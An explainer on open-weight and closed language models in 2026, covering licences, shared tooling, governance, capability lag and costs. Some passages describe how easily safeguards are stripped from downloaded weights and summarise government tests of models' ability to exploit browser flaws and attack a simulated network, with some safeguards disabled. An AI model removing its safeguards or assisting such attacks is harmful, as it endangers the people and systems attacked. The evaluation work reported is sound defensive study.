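# Open-source and commercial developers of language models: how they cooperate, compete and divide over AI policy

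## What open and closed mean for language models, and who builds each

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output by predicting what should follow the input it receives. Companies, universities and public institutes build these models by training them on very large collections of data. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own computers and sell access through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

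Developers who make different choices about openness still share software and compete for many of the same customers. They disagree about whether publishing powerful models is wise and about what governments should do. The terms used in this dispute are confusing. People apply "open source" to releases that differ widely in what they include, and several companies don't fit neatly into an open or closed camp because they publish some models and keep others private.

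### What a download gives you

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real examples and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, over and over, at great expense. The finished model consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, usually called parameters, and is a 1.56-terabyte download, or a little over half a byte per parameter, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

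An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API.

An API customer sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A researcher with the weights can also record the values the model computes in between and change some of them to see how the answer is affected. Much research into how models work internally needs this access. But researchers cannot simply read off from the weights what data the developer used, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the data and the training code.

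Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Closed developers sell a version of this. For example, Amazon's Nova Forge service lets companies mix their own data into the training of Nova models, but only within the service and on Amazon's terms (Amazon, 2025). Someone with a downloaded model can make any change that is technically possible, including removing the safeguards against helping with hacking or weapons. Users can often remove these safeguards easily, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

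Open weights also offer privacy, because a hospital or a bank can run a model on its own machines without sending its prompts to anyone else. Hedlin gives this control over proprietary data as one reason that businesses and researchers like open weights. It also means that the developer can't see how the model is being used, and has no account to suspend or log to search for signs of misuse.

Finally, a downloaded model stays available and unchanged. A company that sells access can retire a model, raise its price or change how it behaves, and its customers have to accept that. With a weight file, Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, anyone can copy it, run it and keep it for ever. Özcan and colleagues describe the same property as having "no undo button". Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the policy dispute depends on which one people have in mind. Sharma adds that a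 country building on someone else's open-weight model keeps that version but still depends on the developer for the next one, a qualification that enthusiasts tend to skip.

Being allowed to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI published in 2025, the smaller fits on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger needs a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, as Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but Kimi K3 would not fit on those two machines.

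Many people therefore use the biggest open-weight models through an API too, from a company that hosts them. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. Customers of a hosting company give up the privacy of running the model on their own machines, but they can switch to another company that runs the same weights, which they can't do with a closed model unless its developer lets other companies offer it.

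### Why open-weight is not open-source

In software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since 1998, when the non-profit Open Source Initiative began maintaining a definition. In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, under which people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

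So that people can use those freedoms in practice, the definition also requires the developer to supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Weights released without the code and data information do not qualify even as "Open Source weights" in the Initiative's sense.

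The treatment of data is a compromise. The text requires the developer to describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share, and to list where to get whatever is public or for sale, but not to provide copies. One argument for this, which All Things Open published, is that a dataset is only loosely like source code, because code gives a computer explicit instructions while training data influences a model through patterns.

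Short summaries of the definition often make it sound stricter than it is. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, include the dataset itself "when allowed". In *Open Language Models* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further and counts a model as open source only if it comes with its training data and code. A model whose developer described the training data thoroughly but published none of it could therefore meet the Initiative's definition but not Lambert's.

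Few well-known models come close to either standard, and most of what the press calls open-source AI is open-weight AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for.

The difference matters for science because other researchers cannot reproduce or properly audit a model whose training data they know nothing about. It matters much less for misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue that access to the weights is what allows people to repurpose a model, and someone who wants to do that has little need for the original training data. Laws define openness in still other ways.

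### What the licences allow

Weights usually come with a licence, and Lambert divides these licences into two broad types, permissive and custom. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek's models use the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert says outright that they are not open-source licences.

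The conditions vary widely. Some concern branding. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Its licence for Kimi K3 goes further. Companies that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit, according to Interconnected, so the clause applies to most of the companies that would want to host K3. Other licences ban particular uses. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma even reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though it is hard to see how Google could do that to a copy on a private disk.

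Developers have changed their licence terms in both directions. Google moved from a custom licence to a permissive one with Gemma 4, while Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tightened their terms. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but with GLM-5.3 it required a security review for companies above $10 billion.

It is uncertain how much these licence terms bind people in practice. Courts have tested few of them, and Lambert says the branding rules have mostly not taken hold. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military use although the licence prohibited it. Licences probably restrain large, visible businesses with lawyers more than the people whom bans on harmful uses are meant to stop.

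### Some hard cases

Meta's Llama models have the best-known nearly open licence. They are open-weight but not open-source under the Initiative's strict definition. The main restriction is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission, which affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals. The definition does not allow a developer to single out users in this way. Llama also comes with an acceptable-use policy, which conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Even without these two restrictions, Llama would not meet the definition, because its training data is undisclosed.

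OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is fully open, with its weights, data and code all published. The OSPO Alliance slides list it among the examples of open-source AI. Lambert, who helped to build it, groups it with Pythia, a set of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with all its data and training code. The best-known examples of full openness come from research groups and public bodies.

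OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, but it released only the final parameters, so the models do not meet the open-source requirements for data and code. Even specialists use the term "open-source" loosely. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, used it in the title of its announcement, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), although "open-weight" is the accurate term.

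The labels "open" and "closed" work much better for models than for companies. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, the third generation of which is described as lightweight in eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*. It keeps its flagship model, Gemini, private, so neither label fits the company as a whole.

Even a single model can go from closed to open. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. It also released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API first, on 23 October 2026, and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Muse Spark Open is likewise a version of a model that Meta had already launched, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot effectively withdraw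 them afterwards.

### Who builds what in late 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a closed developer, since it offers its Claude models only through apps and APIs. Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax in China, and Mistral in France, are known for models with public weights. In the United States, the chip maker Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their data. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

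Many of the largest technology companies do both.

| Developer | Weights published | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | Gemini 4 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (2025) | GPT-6 family |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder |
| Amazon | Ergo | Nova 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3-Max (2025) |

Public statements are a poor guide to these choices. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its models. OpenAI did publish gpt-oss that August, but it offers GPT-6 through ChatGPT and its API. Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 230 other organisations in a July 2026 letter that warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models. But Meta wants to keep its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with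 open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). A company can want the legal freedom to publish weights, or to build on other people's, without wanting to give away its own best product. "The open camp" therefore describes a position on policy, and a company's membership of it is little help in predicting what it will release next.

Commercial motives explain the mixture fairly well. According to Sharma, Alibaba gives Qwen away to draw customers to its cloud business. An analyst in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says wide adoption can extend the influence of a smaller developer such as Moonshot, even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Moonshot can also keep selling access to its own API.

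### A short chronology

The dispute over publishing weights began with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and is small by today's standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI then sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, and didn't release another open-weight language model for more than five years.

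Meta revived the practice among the big companies in February 2023 with LLaMA. Meta planned to give the weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use, under the licence with the 700-million-user clause.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published its weights under an MIT licence. OpenAI had pioneered this kind of model but kept its own version closed. US technology shares fell sharply a week later, and open weights became part of the competition between the United States and China. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025.

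Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Along with them came a technical report and parts of the company's infrastructure code, as described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. American companies have since published large models of their own. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, which Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported as a change of direction, and Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December. Two days later the best open-weight model was still Moonshot's, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed frontier by the measure of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

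## How open and commercial developers work together

Developers who publish their models' weights and those who keep them private use much of the same software to build and run their models. Engineers from rival companies write parts of it together, a mix of cooperation and competition that researchers call "co-opetition". It is most common in general tools that every developer needs and becomes rarer as the work gets closer to a company's best model.

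### Software for training and running models

PyTorch is probably the most important shared tool. Developers use it to define the calculation a model performs. PyTorch then works out how to adjust each weight during training and runs the arithmetic on graphics processors or other AI chips. Meta, then called Facebook, released it in 2016. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta best known for closed models, made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020 and uses it to build those models.

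Hugging Face's Transformers library provides code for downloading, fine-tuning and running published models. vLLM serves a model to many users at once. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 with a method that stores the working memory for each conversation in small blocks. This wastes less of an expensive chip's memory, so the chip can handle more requests.

When a company hosts an open-source project that others contribute to, its own staff can still do most of the work. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, traced the employers of the people who had changed the code of PyTorch, Transformers and TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, up to September 2022. They also interviewed ten contributors from outside the host companies. Meta's staff had made 84% of the changes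 to PyTorch, Google's 85% of those to TensorFlow and Hugging Face's 91% of those to Transformers. Much of the outside work on PyTorch came from Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google, all of which make AI chips.

According to the interviews, chip makers wanted PyTorch to run well on their chips because customers would otherwise buy from a competitor. Engineers from one chip maker therefore met Meta's PyTorch team privately every two weeks to exchange plans for unreleased products. One engineer recalled lobbying Meta to stop AMD's changes from slowing his team's work. Some public discussions referred to confidential information, which made them hard for people outside these meetings to join. The study drew only ten interviews from 350 invitations, and its data end before ChatGPT came out, so it is better evidence of how rivals share a project than of how much they share today.

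Outside companies also worried about relying on software that a single company controls. Hugging Face once moved its serving software, text-generation-inference, from the permissive Apache licence to a restrictive one without consulting contributors. In response, a handful of companies continued with their own copy of the old version. Hugging Face later went back to the Apache licence, but by then one interviewee's company had stopped contributing to its projects.

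Meta dealt with the same worry in September 2022 by giving PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many shared software projects. PyTorch stayed free to use and only the control over it changed, which makes the transfer a useful natural experiment. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, using TensorFlow contributors as a comparison group in some of their tests. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Chip makers accounted for the increase, while cloud providers and app developers participated as much as before. Meta's own participation rose briefly and then dropped sharply.

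Yue and Nagle's explanation is what economists call hold-up. A chip maker that spends a year adapting its products to PyTorch could lose that investment if Meta later developed the software to suit only itself. An app developer has less to lose, so it has less reason to care who controls PyTorch. The pattern fits this account well, but the gain was modest. The 72 outside companies the study focused on made only about 7% of the code changes, while Meta made more than 70%, so even a large rise among them could not replace much of Meta's work. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no role in the analysis.

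### A common way to connect agents to tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a calendar or a database. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so that the makers of AI apps would not each have to write a separate connector for every tool. The maker of a tool writes one program, called an MCP server, that lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a fixed format. Any app that supports MCP can then use the tool, whether the app's model is open or closed.

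Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is of little use to the company unless its rivals adopt it too, because few toolmakers would write a server for one company's app. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

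That month Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for writing instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed goose, an agent program (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By 22 October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations, and its newest members included Ant Group, a Chinese company that publishes its own models (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). On the same day, Deutscher (2026) reported that the foundation had added four more open-source AI tools.

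Members don't all have an equal say. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, paid $350,000 each for the top level of membership, which brings influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects, according to The Stack. None of the eight was a Chinese developer. Amazon Web Services was also among them, and its David Nalley became chair of the governing board. Anthropic said when it transferred MCP that the protocol's existing maintainers would keep making the technical decisions, so the membership fee does not directly buy control over them.

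In the version of 28 July 2026, the maintainers made a large change to MCP by no longer requiring a server to remember a continuing session with each app. A big service can therefore pass each request to whichever of its machines is free. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this a break with the earlier standard. Anyone may use MCP for free, but developers who built on the old version still have to adapt to the maintainers' changes.

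### What it takes to launch an open-weight model

Before people can run a model with a new design, somebody has to add support for it to Transformers, vLLM and similar software, and a mistake in that code can make the model seem worse than it is.

Developers often bring in other companies before a launch. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face, the vLLM project and several chip makers before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had stored most of the weights in a compact format that common software did not yet fully support. An interviewee told Osborne and colleagues that Hugging Face had done similar private work with Meta and with Stability AI, a developer of image models, so that users could run new models on the first day. The interviewee said Hugging Face did not leave this to volunteers because being first brings a large advantage. So even an open release usually starts with a period in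 which only a few chosen partners have access.

### Published tools for safety research

Some companies that keep their best models private publish tools for making models safer. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a safety policy the user writes. Nvidia publishes Nemotron Safety Guard, which screens text for 23 categories of harmful content in nine languages. A developer can use either with any chatbot, including one that runs on a rival company's weights.

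Interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, depends even more on sharing because it needs the weights. In 2024 Google published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for finding meaningful patterns in the internal values of its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In 2025 Anthropic released software that traces which internal features led a model to its answer. Since Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, it demonstrated the software on small models from Google and Meta. Outside researchers can use the method on any open-weight model, but not to check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

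### Closed models for open-source maintainers

AI companies, like most other businesses, rely on open-source programs maintained by small, often unpaid teams. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving some of these teams access to models that are good at finding security flaws.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing started in early April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general sale. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations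 make up less than 4% of the total. The rest is credit for using Anthropic's own model, which presumably costs the company less to provide than the stated price.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The 10,000 includes flaws in the partners' own code, but Anthropic also scanned thousands of open-source projects itself. After a flaw is found, someone must confirm it, write a repair and get users to install it. By convention the finder keeps the flaw private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a repair comes out, whichever is sooner.

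Large numbers of bug reports can overwhelm a small team. The security company Trail of Bits warned that models can produce "a firehose of security findings", many of them false alarms, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. To address this problem, Trail of Bits helped OpenAI design Patch the Planet, a programme within OpenAI's wider security effort, Daybreak. Security engineers check the model's findings before the maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). They also remove duplicates and test the repairs, and participating projects get ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). OpenAI reported that more than 30 projects had agreed to take part by the launch, including the Python programming language and cURL,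 a widely used program for transferring data.

A fix to Python protects everyone who uses it, including developers of competing open-weight models. But the maintainers can use the model only as a service and don't get a copy of it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who takes part, and either could end its programme.

### Nvidia's attempt at joint models

Companies seldom build a model together, but Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 to do so. Its first members included Mistral, the search company Perplexity and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Nvidia (2026), members would share expertise, data and computing power, train a model on Nvidia's cloud service and publish the result. Mistral and Nvidia would first develop a base model, one with only its initial general training, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier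 models*.

Coalition members have contributed to at least one finished model, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. Nvidia had released the model, an open one for long-running agents, by June. This is a looser arrangement than building a model jointly, because Nvidia develops and names the model and remains in charge. Turing Post argues that Nvidia's larger aim is for open development to take place on its own computers and tools.

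### Where cooperation stops and who decides

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on where developers stop sharing. It draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that had published models. The researchers started with 250 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and added community projects that this list had missed. The final sample ranged from Meta's Llama to a volunteer network for African languages. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which was also among the organisations interviewed.

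During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, developers shared data, tools and sometimes computer time. Ai2 found and reported a bug in the way PyTorch shuffled numbers. AI Singapore, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, worked with Meta's Llama team and Google's Gemma team. But some companies treated their training methods as trade secrets, and many developers were reluctant to give away datasets that had cost them a lot to prepare.

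They shared even less in post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into a useful assistant, though there were exceptions. Hugging Face let start-ups test an unfinished version of its SmolLM model, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a dataset that outsiders used to train more than 130 models within three months. Most cooperation came after release, when other people fine-tuned a model, usually without direct contact with its developer.

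Developers that publish a model's weights tend to withhold its training data and training software, as DeepSeek did with R1. Teams at Hugging Face and Ant Group therefore set out to recreate R1's abilities. Closed developers also withhold the weights, and many try to stop others from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation.

Interviews with 17 people can't show how common each practice is. The sample also includes only projects that had released a model, so it probably overstates how much the industry as a whole shares. Even without deliberate sharing, some knowledge spreads when people change jobs. Contributors to BigScience, a volunteer project that built a large open model in 2022, later took code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere.

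Control over shared projects varies a good deal:

| Project | Started by | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | Its maintainers on technical matters; a foundation board on money and strategy |
| TensorFlow | Google | Google |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| MCP | Anthropic | Its maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation |
| LM Evaluation Harness, a tool for testing models | EleutherAI | EleutherAI's core team |
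| Llama | Meta | Meta |

A project with many contributors can still be controlled by a few people. BigScience had more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations, but Hugging Face's chief scientist made the final decisions. Foundations have done the most to share control of software, but they have barely begun to do so with models. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) found no company that had handed a model to a neutral foundation, although the Linux Foundation hosts RWKV, a community-built model. One likely reason is that improving a model takes expensive computing, whereas anyone with a laptop can fix a line of code.

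### Why companies give work away

Osborne also studied why companies donate software. He examined 43 AI projects donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022, read the pitches and announcements, surveyed the maintainers and interviewed twelve people. All sixteen maintainers who answered the survey said that attracting new contributors was an important reason, and 63% said the same of influencing industry standards. The survey was small, and Osborne worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor.

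More contributors can make software cheaper to develop, but the saving is easy to exaggerate. Outsiders made less than a fifth of the changes to PyTorch under Meta, and one maintainer in Osborne's study had rejected contributions that weren't good enough. Meta may have gained more from other people's research. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity made it easier for the company to use outside discoveries, because they already ran on its software.

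A company can gain more from setting the standard than from the code itself. If most developers learn its tools, it has to adapt less to everyone else's. Several of Osborne's interviewees thought that Meta gave PyTorch away to finish off TensorFlow, and one called the move "a death knell" for it. These interviewees worked on other projects, and no PyTorch maintainer answered the survey, so their view of Meta's motives is informed speculation. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* adds that wide adoption can build a set of related products that discourages customers from switching to a competitor.

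Staff at the Beijing Academy told Linåker and colleagues that open releases also helped the academy recruit researchers who might otherwise have gone into industry. People in Thailand's technology sector made the related point that nobody talks about a model they can't try.

The last motive is to increase demand for something else the company sells. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one makes people buy more of the other, as with printers and ink. A company that sells a complement to its model can sometimes make more money by giving the model away. For example, a hypothetical cloud company has already trained a model and makes a monthly profit of $30 on the computing each customer uses. If it keeps the weights private and charges another $40 a month for the model, it gets 1,000 customers and makes $70,000 a month. If it publishes the weights and charges only for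 computing, 3,000 people use the model. It makes $90,000 a month if all of them rent its computers.

But people can run a published model anywhere. If half of the 3,000 go to a cheaper host, the company makes only $45,000, which is less than it would have made by charging. To make more, it needs to keep at least 2,334 of the 3,000, or about 78%.

By this reasoning, Nvidia is in an unusually good position because it sells chips to many competing hosts and can profit whichever one a customer picks. Alibaba, which uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud, runs more risk of losing them to another provider. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and if it published Claude's weights, it would have no large computing business to make up for the lost sales. Anthropic does benefit from sharing MCP, because every new tool that works with the protocol makes Claude more useful to paying customers.

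## How open and closed models compete on capability and price

Companies choosing between closed and open-weight models weigh capability against price. The best closed models are more capable, but open-weight models are usually cheaper. Researchers often express the difference in capability as a lag, the time it takes open models to match closed ones.

### How to measure the lag

Lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score on a test. It runs from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the date the open-weight model's weights came out.

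Suppose closed model A comes out on 1 January and scores 60, B on 1 April and scores 70, and C on 1 August and scores 85. An open-weight model that comes out on 1 July also scores 70. B was the first closed model to reach that score, so the lag is 91 days, or about three months. If nobody publishes a better open-weight model, the lag grows by one day each day and reaches four months on 1 August.

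The lag can differ greatly between tests. If the open-weight model only equals A on a second test, its lag there is 181 days, about twice as long. The lag is also longer when counted from the date a closed model was finished. If B's developer had the finished model on 1 February and waited two months to release it, the open-weight model was five months behind what that company could do. Outsiders seldom know such dates, so published estimates count from a closed model's public release and probably understate the lag.

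### Estimates from 2026

Raschka measured the lag on a general index in December, and the research group Epoch AI did so in May with an index of its own. In October it added a figure for cybersecurity, which appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the same field in July, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

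| Source | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best available on each day from January to May | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

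Raschka's scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. He used its Progress Index because the tests behind its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, but Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, puts it only in the low 40s on version 5. Raschka measures the lag from the day the weights came out, 12 days after Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. Counting from the start of sales would cut the lag at release from 64 days to 52.

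Raschka's figures for earlier models show the gap between open models and the frontier widening and then narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. A founder of the AI company Doubleword had used a similar chart to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

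Epoch's method makes more allowance for small differences. Its index combines many benchmarks into one uncertain score, so Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model to have a higher best-estimate score, the average lag would have been six months. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight models were also 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter six-month figure.

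Open-weight models also tend to lag further behind closed models on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private ones, against 4 to 6 on the public ones. Epoch suggests this is because open developers work harder at raising their scores on well-known tests. A buyer with an unusual task should probably expect a longer lag than the headline figures.

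The lag in AISI's tests ranged from four to seven months, partly depending on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had only a few of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

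Most of the models in these estimates need expensive hardware. Epoch found in August 2025 that the lag was up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

### Why Kimi K3 could be close and far behind at once

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They found it significantly less capable than the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

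ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on the intermediate stages, with an overall score of 32% against 24%.

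The other test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI and CAISI estimate that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

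The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less help with such attacks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

These results are compatible with Raschka's lag of 95 days for K3, partly because a lag in months and a gap in points measure different things. In the invented example, the open-weight model and the best closed model have the same score on 1 July. When C comes out a month later, the open-weight model falls 15 points behind, but its lag grows only from three months to four. Something similar happened in cybersecurity. According to AISI, two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. A model released in July that didn't match that jump could be only a few months behind and still be far less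 capable.

Raschka's figure also describes general ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before the release of K3's weights. K3 seems to have caught up with that spring's models in general ability but not in hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason.

But an open-weight model can lag less in cyber ability than in overall ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found that it matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability, which put it about six months behind overall and four in cybersecurity. CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

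In August Zhipu, also called Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it was close to American models, while in October Epoch put it six to seven months behind. Both assessments may be right if progress over those months was modest, but not if it included a large jump.

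### What open-weight models cost to run

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A closed developer can set its price to recover the cost of both training and running the model. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training costs to recover and usually competes with other hosts of the same model, so prices tend to fall towards the cost of running the model.

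Open models can be much cheaper to run. AISI compared the cost of its simulated attacks at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because a model with a lower price per token may need many more tokens to finish a task, AISI also compared the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

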